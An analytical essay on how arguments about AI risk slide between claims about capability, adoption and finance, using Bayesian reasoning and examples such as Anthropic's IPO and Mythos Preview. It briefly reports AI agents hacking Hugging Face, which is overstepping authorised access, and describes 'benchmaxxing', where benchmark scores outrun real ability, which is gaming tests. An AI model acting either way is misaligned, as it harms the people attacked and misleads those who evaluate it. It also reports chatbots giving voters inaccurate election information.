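# Equivocation between capability, adoption and financial claims in arguments about AI risk

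## Three kinds of claim about AI and how arguments slide between them

Some researchers and company executives warn that artificial intelligence (AI) poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a catastrophe from which humanity would never recover. Others think these warnings are exaggerated and point to more ordinary harms. People on every side cite facts about what AI systems can do, how much people use them, and how much money the industry earns, spends and attracts. These three kinds of fact are only loosely related, but many arguments start with one kind and draw a conclusion about another without explaining the step.

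Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it or uses it well, whether or not anyone uses it that way in practice. Frontier capability is the capability of the strongest systems, including unreleased ones. In 2026, for example, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps on their own) from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The technology investor Roger McNamee (2026), in *AI’s ‘existential risks’ are all hype*, cites the hack as a possible felony and, at the least, negligence. The hack is also evidence of capability, since the agents succeeded. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), a paper on AI policy, warns against confusing capability with productivity, welfare or social value, because a system can beat people at selected tasks without bringing benefits on the same scale.

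Adoption, also called diffusion, is how many people and organisations use AI, how often and for what. A single number rarely captures it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan noted in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, that a reported 40% of American adults use generative AI, yet it accounts for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. People can therefore call adoption fast or slow depending on which figure they cite.

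A financial claim is about revenue, profit, investment, share prices or company valuations (the total price investors put on a company). In November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. The price of $83 a share was above the initial range of $70 to $78 and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) compares the same valuation with an earlier expectation of $2 trillion. Whether the price looks like strong demand or a disappointment therefore depends on which earlier figure it is compared with.

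### Words that change sense

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the argument seems valid when it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: death is the end of life, happiness is the end of life, and so death is happiness. "End" means stopping in the first premise and purpose in the second. Each premise is plausible in its own sense, but the conclusion follows only if "end" means the same thing in both, and no single meaning makes both plausible.

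The same mistake is much harder to see in "AI works". A model that passes the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, works in the sense of capability. Narayanan replies that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions, so the model may still not work in the sense of helping a law firm. And a tool that helps the firm may lose money for the company that sells it. In a 2025 television interview quoted in The Felder Report's *The Big AI Con* (2025), McNamee complained that politicians, chief executives, journalists and investors had bought into AI without much thought about "whether it's going to work". A politician might take that as a question about the technology, while an investor might take it as a question about returns. Suppose somebody argues that AI can't hurt anyone because AI doesn't work and a technology that doesn't work can't hurt anyone. If the evidence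 for the first premise is that buyers have made no profit, "work" means something different in the second.

"Progress" is also ambiguous, as the reception of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows. Many people found the model's capabilities disappointing, and some of them warmed to the view of Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor that AI will change society slowly. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the two rejected this support. Their thesis is that effects on society will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it. They also thought GPT-5 had made progress in adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. GPT-5 switched between models automatically,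 and the use of thinking models rose dramatically. People can also make the opposite mistake and treat progress in capability as progress in adoption. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the pair's work, argues that AI researchers overestimate AI's effect on the world outside the lab because they measure progress mainly by benchmarks (standard tests of capability).

"Hype" has at least three senses. In the Financial Times column *AI's double bubble trouble*, Thornhill (2025) reported warnings from the International Monetary Fund, the Bank of England and several large banks that valuations had risen to levels last seen in the dotcom crash. Thornhill took their implicit message to be that AI is overhyped. In the same column, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called AI "underhyped, not overhyped", because it will one day far exceed human cognitive abilities. The institutions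 were talking about prices and Schmidt about the technology, so they could all be right. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI, believes both that AI will transform the economy and that there is a bubble in which many people will lose money. According to the blurb for *The AI bubble is a good thing*, Sifted's podcast of the Schmidt interview, Schmidt argues that the technology is "undervalued", an ambiguous word that can refer to its price or its importance.

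The third sense of "hype" is publicity that serves the seller. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), by Leigh Phillips, discusses the charge of "criti-hype", the idea that alarm about AI exaggerates its power and so helps the big technology companies. Phillips accepts that the hype is real but insists that the dangers are too. These claims are compatible, since a company can oversell a product that is also dangerous.

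The term "AI risk" may cause the most trouble, because it can refer to extinction or to a stock market crash. West (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, spoke of concentrated risk in the economy that could do great damage whether or not the "AI bubble" bursts. This use of the word is legitimate, but it has nothing to do with machines escaping control. The title of LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* treats the two senses as rivals, as if only one threat could be real and evidence for one counted against the other. Even when the danger is technical, risk differs from capability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the amount of harm depends on where and how people deploy the system.

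### Equivocation and weak inference

An argument can move from one kind of claim to another without changing what its words mean. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models (the technology behind chatbots). In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he recalls having warned that these models lack reliability, and adds that the finding of no return on investment in many studies "seems to bear that out". Marcus means the same thing by reliability throughout. He openly uses a financial result as a proxy for it, a quantity that stands in for the one that matters because it is easier to observe.

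This argument is weak as it stands because it lacks a bridging premise, a statement that connects one kind of evidence to the other. The premise could be that when companies earn no return on AI, the main reason is that the models make too many errors. Once this is stated, others can check it, for example by looking at whether the companies in those studies blamed errors, untrained staff, the price, or choosing tasks with little to gain. If errors are the usual reason, the argument becomes a decent one.

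Replacing the suspicious word with its meaning in each place it occurs is a simple way to tell the two faults apart. This doesn't change Marcus's argument. But the argument that AI can't hurt anyone because it "doesn't work" becomes "AI has earned its buyers no profit; a technology that can't do anything can't hurt anyone; so AI can't hurt anyone." The conclusion now follows only if we add the premise that unprofitable technologies can't do anything. Clearing up an equivocation often leaves a weak inference like this. Some can be repaired, but this one probably can't, since nobody would defend the premise it needs. How strongly a repaired argument supports its conclusion is a question of probability.

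### From methods to adoption, with money alongside

Bridging premises are necessary because several things have to happen between a technical advance and its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain with four stages: researchers develop methods that give models their capabilities, companies turn the models into products, early users learn what to do with the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives a shorter version with a legal example. The next version of a language model is an invention, a better legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms widely adopt the tool.

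Each stage has its own measure and obstacles. The first three columns below follow Narayanan's slides, and the fourth adds the financial figures for each stage.

| Stage | Example | Usual measure | Related financial figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Spending on research and training |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users | Price of the service against the cost of running it |
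| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps | Surveys | Sales revenue |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Customers' profits, economic growth |

A high score in one row guarantees nothing in the next. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the parts of a job that AI speeds up are often not the ones that hold the job back, and the real bottlenecks persist because of regulation and other outside constraints. They also complain that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can put a new capability in front of hundreds of millions of users almost overnight, but that tells us who has access, and what matters is who uses it, for how long and for what. O’Reilly draws the general lesson from their essay that the pace of adoption, rather than the pace of innovation, sets the tempo of technological change. (The pair hold that risks, too, arise at deployment,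 which is more contentious.)

The table has no row for valuations. An investor who buys shares in an AI company is betting on all four stages and on that company's share of the proceeds. Investment also affects the earlier stages, because it pays for the computing power and researchers behind the next round of methods. Financial evidence is therefore hard to interpret: spending can cause later capability, revenue is mostly a result of adoption, and a share price is a forecast that may be wrong.

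### From poor returns to "hype"

*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses debates about AI risk by breaking them into single premises and labelling each one as factual, causal, a forecast and so on. The same treatment, with labels for capability, adoption and finance, helps with McNamee's article, which appeared in The Nerve in October 2026. McNamee's conclusion is that the industry's talk of existential risk is hype. The main premises around it are these:

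1. Hardly any business customers seem to pay more for AI services than it costs the vendor to provide them. (Financial.)
2. Surveys of companies indicate that the promised productivity gains have been slow to arrive. (Adoption, or more exactly its effects.)
3. Large language models may be a dead end, because their errors are unfixable. (Capability.)
4. The industry talked about existential risk so that AI would seem inevitable and its makers would escape blame for the harm it does. (Motive, which is none of the three.)

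McNamee gives only the fourth as a reason for the charge of hype. The first two are part of a general case that AI has fallen short, and the third explains why the industry may be heading for financial trouble. But a reader who concludes that the poor returns have made extinction less likely is relying on the first two, which raises the question of what would justify that inference.

For the first, the bridge would have to be that a system which sells below cost cannot be dangerous, or become so. It is hard to see why anyone would believe this. Whether the price of a service covers its cost depends on competition as well as on quality. Marcus, who shares McNamee's doubts about the business, explains the missing profits partly by the fact that rival companies use very similar techniques and have to undercut each other. On that account there could be several highly capable systems and no profit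 in any of them. (The premise itself is also difficult to check from outside. Anthropic's revenue came to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and then to $11.5 billion in a single quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), but revenue alone doesn't reveal whether customers cover their costs.)

The second premise needs the further assumption that if AI were capable enough to be dangerous, companies would already be more productive. This is less absurd, since a system that could do almost any job would presumably affect productivity statistics at some point, but the effect may be delayed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that current figures "cut both ways". The lack of an effect on the whole economy fits slow integration, but it also fits the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which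 gains stay hidden while firms reorganise and appear later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects and are not much worried about superintelligence, but they don't infer the second view from the first. Their safety argument is that people can keep AI systems under control, and they point out that one can accept their economic argument and reject this one.

McNamee's third premise is the right kind of claim, because it is about what the systems can do. But McNamee qualifies it with "may", and it does not establish that the systems are harmless. An error rate that ruins a product for a bank may matter little to an attacker, who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once. The hack of Hugging Face, which McNamee cites a few paragraphs earlier, also counts against inferring harmlessness from unreliability. Existential risk also concerns future systems, and McNamee grants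 that AI "may one day be transformative".

The remaining argument appeals to motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia classes this as a circumstantial ad hominem, which rejects a view because it serves the speaker's interests. An interested party's word deserves less trust, but the view can still be correct. McNamee's financial premises give much stronger support to the article's other conclusion, that the industry's finances may endanger the whole economy, because both concern finance.

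### From large investment to large capability

Schmidt's argument goes in the opposite direction. Thornhill had raised the possibility that AI companies would overbuild and go bust, as the telecoms company Global Crossing did. Schmidt answered that the people putting in their money believe the long-run return is enormous. "Why else would they take the risk?" he asked. "These people are not stupid." Strictly, this is a claim about returns. But it came alongside the prediction that AI will far surpass human thinking, and a thought experiment about what a company would be worth if it reached artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work) and then superintelligence. Many people who cite the scale of investment make the full journey, which has four steps:

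1. Investors are putting very large sums into AI. (Financial.)
2. They do so because they expect enormous returns. (A claim about beliefs.)
3. They are not stupid, so the returns will probably come. (Financial.)
4. Returns that large require AI far beyond today's, so such AI is probably coming. (Capability.)

The second step does not follow from the first, because there are several other good reasons to invest. An investor may hope to sell to someone else at a higher price. McNamee sees Anthropic's share sale this way, as a chance for the existing owners to cash out. Or an investor may think success is unlikely but still find the bet worth making. Thornhill likens some valuations to expensive lottery tickets. Suppose a company would be worth $20 trillion with superintelligence and $0.5 trillion without it. A buyer who puts the chance of superintelligence at only about 5% could then reasonably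 value the company at $1.5 trillion.

The third step assumes that intelligent investors are rarely wrong together about a new technology, which history gives reason to doubt. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Bubble*, the transcript of a conference call, Matthew Scherer recalls the American railroad bubble of the 1870s, which ended in a long depression although railroads really were revolutionary. Those investors were right about the technology and still lost their money. This partly helps Schmidt's case, since it means a crash wouldn't show that AI is weak. But it also breaks the link between returns and capability on which the fourth step depends. A company could earn vast sums from office software and advertising without being close to superintelligence. In Schmidt's thought experiment, superintelligence leads to a high valuation, but it is a logical error to infer superintelligence from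 a high valuation.

A better argument linking investment to capability does not rely on investors' judgment. Its premise is that money buys computing power and research, which have tended to produce more capable models. The question is then how much capability each further billion buys, which people can investigate. McNamee, for one, denies that the promised benefits of larger training sets and data centres have appeared, so he and someone making this argument would at least be disagreeing about the same thing.

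An argument that relies on investors' judgement has to accept that judgement when investors are frightened too. Jacobin's *Wall Street Is Getting Very Nervous About AI* (2026), by Branko Marcetic, maintains that the AI companies' projections don't add up, and that we know this because the people with money on the line are acting accordingly. This is Schmidt's premise with the opposite conclusion, though Marcetic's inference is more modest, moving only from one financial claim to another. On 16 November 2026, as technology shares fell sharply, Marcus wrote in *Game over, man* (2026) that the bubble looked to have finally popped. Two days later, news broke that Anthropic had priced its shares above the initial range. Anyone who infers AI's capability from investors' behaviour would have had to lower their estimate on the Monday and raise it on the Wednesday, although the models had not changed.

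## When evidence of one kind bears on another

A premise that links evidence of one kind to a claim of another usually has exceptions. Capable systems sometimes go unused, and firms sometimes buy tools that don't work. An adoption or revenue figure therefore supports a claim about capability only to the extent that the figure would be more probable if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule uses the ratio of those two probabilities to calculate how much belief in the claim should change.

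### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and a probability of 75% means odds of 3. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If a medical test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), evidence supports a claim only if it is more probable when the claim is true than when it is false. Low use of AI, for example, is consistent with weak AI, but if it is just as probable with strong AI, it is no evidence either way. The entry also points out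 that people who start from different odds can agree on how well a claim predicts the evidence, which helps them find out what they disagree about.

In an example with made-up numbers, somebody gives a 50% probability to the claim that a group of new AI models can do most office work. A survey then finds that few firms use the models. If the claim is false, the probability of low use is 90% rather than 100%, because firms might still buy the models out of enthusiasm. If the claim is true, the probability of low use depends on how much time firms have had to respond.

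| | Six months after release | Five years after release |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of low use if the models can do the work | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability of low use if they can't | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 1/9 |
| Probability of the claim after the survey | 50% | 10% |

If a survey finds low adoption at six months, the result doesn't change the probability that the models are excellent, because hardly any firm would have reorganised its work by then even if they were. At five years, the same result reduces that probability from 50% to 10%.

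This result depends heavily on the 0.1, which assumes that five years is nearly always enough. If slow adoption of a capable model had a probability of 0.6 after five years, the claim's probability would fall only to 40%. History gives some reason to expect long delays, at least in productivity. Fortune (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs analysis of how personal computers affected American industries after 1981. Computers slightly reduced productivity for four years, produced statistically significant gains only after eight, and had their peak effect in year 12. If AI follows the same path from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, significant gains will arrive around 2030 at the earliest. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a paper on measuring what firms could gain from AI, gives lags of up to 20–30 years for major general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. Productivity gains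 come later than use, so these delays don't carry over directly to a survey of who uses AI.

People can overuse the delay as an excuse, though. The AITG paper calls it the "definitive answer" to the question of where the return on AI is, which is too strong, because a technology that will never pay off looks much the same in its early years as one that will pay off later. And anyone who says that low use is equally probable with weak and strong models can't cite high use as evidence that models are strong. If low use has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, high use has a probability of 0.1 in both.

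It is also unclear what date the delay should be measured from. AI companies release new models every few months, so the newest ones always fall in the six-month column of a survey, even though chatbots have been around for years. A firm that has already trained its staff and connected its files to an older model can switch to a better one quickly, so the right delay for a new model is probably somewhere between the time since its release and the time since chatbots first appeared. Finally, the evidence is a survey figure, which can differ from actual use. Several early papers took low figures from the US Census Bureau as a sign of slow diffusion, although the Bureau found higher rates when it asked broader questions, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*.

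### How direct evidence makes indirect evidence redundant

So far the survey has been the only evidence. Often there are also tests of what the models can do, and these can leave adoption data with little to add. The relevant idea is screening off, which comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time* (1956). Suppose two things tend to occur together because a third causes both. Once we know whether the third has occurred, learning about one of the two gives us no more evidence about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) illustrates this with a barometer. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. If we already know that the pressure has dropped, a storm is just as probable even if the barometer is broken and shows no change.

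In arguments about AI risk, adoption is often evidence about a risk only because it is evidence about capability. For example, low adoption can make it seem less probable that a model would succeed in a cyberattack it carries out alone, because low adoption suggests that the models are weak. But if we knew exactly how capable the models were, we would learn nothing more from adoption figures about whether the attack would succeed.

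Nobody observes capability directly, only the results of tests, which contain errors. Judea Pearl shows in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (2012) that adjusting for a noisy measurement of a common cause does not remove all of the correlation between its effects, however large the sample. Adoption data therefore still adds information when the test of capability is noisy.

The office example shows how much one kind of evidence can bear on another. Suppose that after five years few firms use the models, but the models have passed a test of office work. The figures are again made up, and they depend on the assumption that the test's errors are unrelated to firms' reasons for not using the models.

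| How often models pass the test | Probability of the claim after a pass | After a pass and low use |
|---|---|---|
| 60% if capable, 30% if not | 67% | 18% |
| 99% if capable, 1% if not | 99% | 92% |
| 99.9% if capable, 0.1% if not | 99.9% | 99.1% |

The adoption figure changes the conclusion when the test is poor but hardly matters when the test is the best one. Low use divides the odds by nine in every row, but when the odds are already 999 to 1, this makes little difference to the probability. A reader of *Hug the Query*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on preferring direct evidence, asked whether such cases involve screening at all or whether it is "just because the probability is so close to 100%". Here, the high probability is the reason. Capability itself does the screening, and a test can stand in for it only to the extent that the test reveals capability.

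Real tests have at least one known source of error, "benchmaxxing", which the research group Epoch AI discusses in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*. Developers concentrate on achieving high scores even while their models lag at the abilities the benchmarks are supposed to measure. This raises the share of weak models that pass, and so lowers the likelihood ratio of a pass. Pearl shows that analysts who know a measurement's error rates can correct for them, and that they can estimate those rates by measuring a smaller sample more carefully. For AI, this could mean having experts grade a few hundred tasks by hand and comparing the results with the benchmark. The corrected estimate is more uncertain when the measurement is noisier, and it will be wrong if the error rates are wrong. If capable and incapable models pass equally often, no correction can help, because the test results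 contain no information about capability.

Adoption data are most useful when users have tried something that benchmarks left out. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that an expert's opinion should count for very little once we understand the expert's arguments, because the opinion was a result of those arguments. Similarly, if firms buy AI because they have read its benchmark scores, their purchases add no evidence beyond the scores. But if they have tried it for three months on their own invoices and then cancelled, they have learned something about its reliability that the benchmark may have missed. To judge what adoption data add, a forecaster should find out how the firms made their decision.

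Investors' confidence in AI is also a kind of authority, and it matters less when people can test a model directly. *Hug the Query* gives the example of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who had more authority than the Wright brothers. Anyone who could follow the brothers' calculations had less need of authority, and anyone who watched the plane fly had no need of it. Watching a model complete a task is closer to watching the plane fly. Yudkowsky allows that authority never loses all its weight, since experts are more likely to know of counterevidence. Investors, too, may have seen an unreleased model or a company's private accounts, and their behaviour is then some evidence about things that outsiders can't test.

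### Why high use shows more than low use

Heavy, repeated use is good evidence that a system can do something, because people who return to a tool every day, when they could easily stop, have in effect tested it on their own problems. The technology analyst Benedict Evans writes in *GenAI's adoption puzzle* that social media companies learned that weekly and monthly user counts meant little, because an app that someone opened once a month wasn't really working for that person. He asks whether ChatGPT is really working for people who use it only once a week, and notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, always cites weekly users.

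Low use is much weaker evidence that a capability is missing, because many other things can cause low use. Suppose we want to know whether models can draft contracts. If they can, the probability that lawyers use them for this every day might be only 0.3, given the other obstacles to adoption. If they can't, it might be 0.01, since few lawyers would persist with a tool that fails. Finding daily use then multiplies the odds that models can draft contracts by 30, which raises a probability of 50% to 97%. Finding no daily use multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.99, which lowers the probability only to 41%. This imbalance shrinks as the obstacles disappear, which is why low use was such strong evidence in the five-year column above.

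A capable AI system can go largely unused simply because it is too expensive. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes a hypothetical AI with human-level abilities that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Hardly any firm would use it for office work, so a survey of firms would barely detect it. Kokotajlo expects new capabilities to appear first in very expensive systems and to become cheaper as computing costs fall and algorithms improve.

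High use is evidence of capability only at the tasks people bring to the system, so a billion people asking for recipes and help with emails tells us little about whether it can run an accounts department. Use also has to be voluntary to be good evidence. The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* suggests that middle managers may set up AI projects to satisfy their superiors and quietly wind them down later. While they last, these projects count as adoption, but they mostly reflect what the superiors wanted.

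### What else moves adoption and money

Regulation can keep a capable system out of a whole industry. The online post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the view that governments will prevent AI from bringing innovations to fields such as housing and medicine, so there could be very powerful AI tools that don't make everybody rich. Where this is true, low use in hospitals has a likelihood ratio near 1, which makes it very weak evidence about capability. Regulation wouldn't explain low use in advertising, where the legal barriers are lower, so comparing industries is one way to check whether regulation is responsible.

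Firms also need complementary investments in skills, data and working practices, without which the technology is of little use to them. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that firms which had invested in remote work were better placed to deploy generative AI, because they had built up technical skills and the capacity to coordinate people. (The study relies on hiring data and may miss employees who use AI informally.) All these firms could buy much the same models, so differences in AI capability can't explain the differences between them.

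Profits can be just as misleading. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that large American companies in the early stages of adopting AI were 1–3% less profitable than non-adopters, while companies that had embedded it deeply were around 6% more profitable. Whether AI appears to work therefore depends on which group one looks at, and neither result settles the question, since profitable companies may find it easier to pay for a deep reorganisation. The study also found no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee.

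Microsoft cites research on such delays to support the claim that slow organisations, rather than weak models, explain the gap between what AI can do and what companies do with it. Microsoft has an interest in this explanation because it sells AI to these organisations, but the explanation can be tested by looking at new companies, which have no old structures to rebuild. If new companies use AI heavily for the same work that established companies still do by hand, organisation is the likelier obstacle. If they also try it and give up, the models are probably too weak.

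Interest rates affect the financial evidence most. Much of the price of an AI company depends on profits that investors expect many years from now, and higher rates make those profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in twenty years is worth about $55 now at an interest rate of 3%, and about $31 at 6%. If a share price depended entirely on profits twenty years away, a rise in rates from 3% to 6% would reduce it by 44%, even without any news about AI.

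Fashion is harder to measure. The Economist reports that nearly two-thirds of executives at S&P 500 companies mentioned AI in recent earnings calls. An executive who is afraid of looking outdated may buy AI tools, and an investor with the same fear may buy AI shares. Adoption and investment then rise together for a reason unrelated to capability. Capability and fashion are both common causes here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses such cases. Even when we know about one cause, the effects remain correlated because of the other. A forecaster who treats rising adoption and investment as independent signs of capability will therefore be too confident.

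Simple trends create a similar problem. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also on Reichenbach's principle, gives Elliott Sober's example of bread prices in Britain and water levels in Venice. Both have risen for centuries, so they are correlated, although presumably neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Benchmark scores, AI revenue and investment have all risen since 2022, but their similar graphs are weak evidence of how they are connected. It would be more informative to know whether revenue rises faster than usual in the months after an unusually large improvement in the models.

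### Money as evidence and money as a cause

The blog Conversable Economist (2025) describes how the stock market can both reflect what AI does and affect it. The share prices of AI companies depend on how much value their products create, so prices are a possible sign of what the products can do. A falling stock market also makes it more expensive for companies to raise capital, which affects what they can build.

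Pearl's notation makes the difference precise. P(y | x) is the probability of y when we observe x, while P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when someone intervenes to set x. A storm is more probable when we see a barometer falling, but not when we push the needle down by hand.

Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates and investors respond by putting an extra $100 billion into AI. Their investment is almost no evidence of what today's models can do, because they were responding to the rate cut. The money can still improve future models as much as any other $100 billion, since it buys the same chips and pays the same researchers. Now suppose a few people who have seen an impressive unreleased model buy existing shares in its developer. Their purchase is good evidence of the model's capability if outsiders learn why they made it. But it does little to pay for research, because the money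 goes to the previous shareholders. The developer would have received the money if it had sold them new shares.

Someone who uses investment as evidence therefore has to show that investors know something about the models that isn't already public. The argument that investment leads to better models doesn't depend on this premise.

Economic growth is further from capability. Kokotajlo calls an acceleration in world economic output an effect of advances in AI rather than their cause, and compares using output to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict fossil fuel consumption. Revenue is less straightforward because it is partly a result of what the models can do and partly a source of money for the next ones. Timing helps separate these roles. Revenue from 2026 can't have paid for a model finished in 2025, so if the two are connected, either the model helped bring in the revenue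 or something else, such as fashion, affected both.

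## Which dangers depend on capability, on adoption and on finance

A revenue or usage figure can be good evidence about one danger of AI and nearly useless for another, because the dangers have different causes. One way to sort them is to imagine changing one quantity and keeping the rest the same. For example, if every office worker stopped using AI tomorrow but the strongest models still existed, far fewer people would lose their jobs to AI, while a criminal with access to one of those models would be as dangerous as before. The table applies this test to five dangers.

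| Danger | Main driver | What else matters | Mostly beside the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse by a few people, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon | Capability of the best model the attackers can get | Safeguards, and how quickly defenders respond | Average use at work; AI companies' profits |
| Loss of control inside a developer | Capability of the developer's own models, released or not | How the models tend to behave, and what access staff give them | Number of customers; revenue |
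| Job losses | Adoption by employers | Whether AI does the work well and cheaply enough | Hacking ability; share prices |
| Mass misinformation | Adoption by the public | Error rates, persuasiveness, and what people would otherwise have read | Scores in advanced mathematics; valuations |
| Financial instability from AI investment | Debt, valuations and financial ties between companies | Whether AI revenue meets expectations | Whether a model could escape human control |

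The last column concerns the danger at a given moment. But over several years investment pays for more capable models, so anyone forecasting misuse in 2030 has to account for investment too.

The risk of misuse depends on how many people have access to a model, but hardly at all on how much most of them use it. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt a serious attack. If a thousand people have access, the chance that they include such a person is about one in ten thousand. If 500 million have access, they probably include about 50 such people, whether the other users spend two minutes a week with the model or half their working day.

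Job losses, by contrast, depend mainly on adoption. Even if a model could replace every junior writer, none would lose their job to it while employers ignored it. The effect so far seems small. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review set up by governments, found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. AI can reduce jobs without being adopted only if employers stop hiring because they expect it to do the work soon. In that case the losses result from a belief about capability, which may be mistaken.

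### A powerful model with few users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software, and backed this programme, Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in credits.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. It separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it, for example to run the attacker's own code. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure the second skill, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.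 Sceptics had objected that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. But some of those comparisons used an earlier version of Mythos Preview, and others used benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

The evidence on finding weaknesses is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a leap in capability, the large amount of searching that Project Glasswing paid for, or both. Earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor weakness in curl, a code library that people and AI tools had already searched thoroughly. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding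 weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lies in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which weaknesses are serious.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it outperformed earlier models, with significant improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. In one simulation it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done. But as the technology journalist Tom Quinn pointed out, the tests could not establish whether it could do much against well-defended systems.

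Anthropic kept the number of Mythos Preview users small because of the model's strength, so a survey of businesses in April 2026 would hardly have registered it. Epoch AI expects that if such capabilities became widely available, developers would have to fix security weaknesses much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The restriction gave them some time to do this. In June Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, as it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). After that, the danger from this class of model depended partly on how well those safeguards worked.

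### Wrong answers about voting

Telling someone how to register to vote takes far less skill than breaking into a computer network, but chatbots often got it wrong before the American midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services, using questions drawn from Google's most common search suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers on the practicalities of voting in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

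Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported the test and the companies' replies in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026). Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. If so, Anthropic had both the most alarming hacking model and the least reliable chatbot on polling rules, which is a good reason not to treat capability as a single quantity.

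Other tests found similar problems. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, asked chatbots general questions about voting, in English. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 12% of the responses could mislead voters, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) checked more than 3,000 guides and found mention of a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots had often relied on websites that appeared to have been written with AI, so one system can repeat another's errors.

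These errors matter because so many people ask. Schaul and Duncan cite a survey in which two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. If each of them asked one question about how to vote and the answers were as unreliable as in Gardner's October sample, about 24,000 people in every million would get an answer that could mislead them (1,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.059). The true figure is probably lower, because many of them will have asked about candidates instead and because ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, did better than average. Halving either the number of users or the error rate would halve the figure. This danger therefore shrinks as models become more reliable, unlike the danger of misuse, which grows as models get better at hacking.

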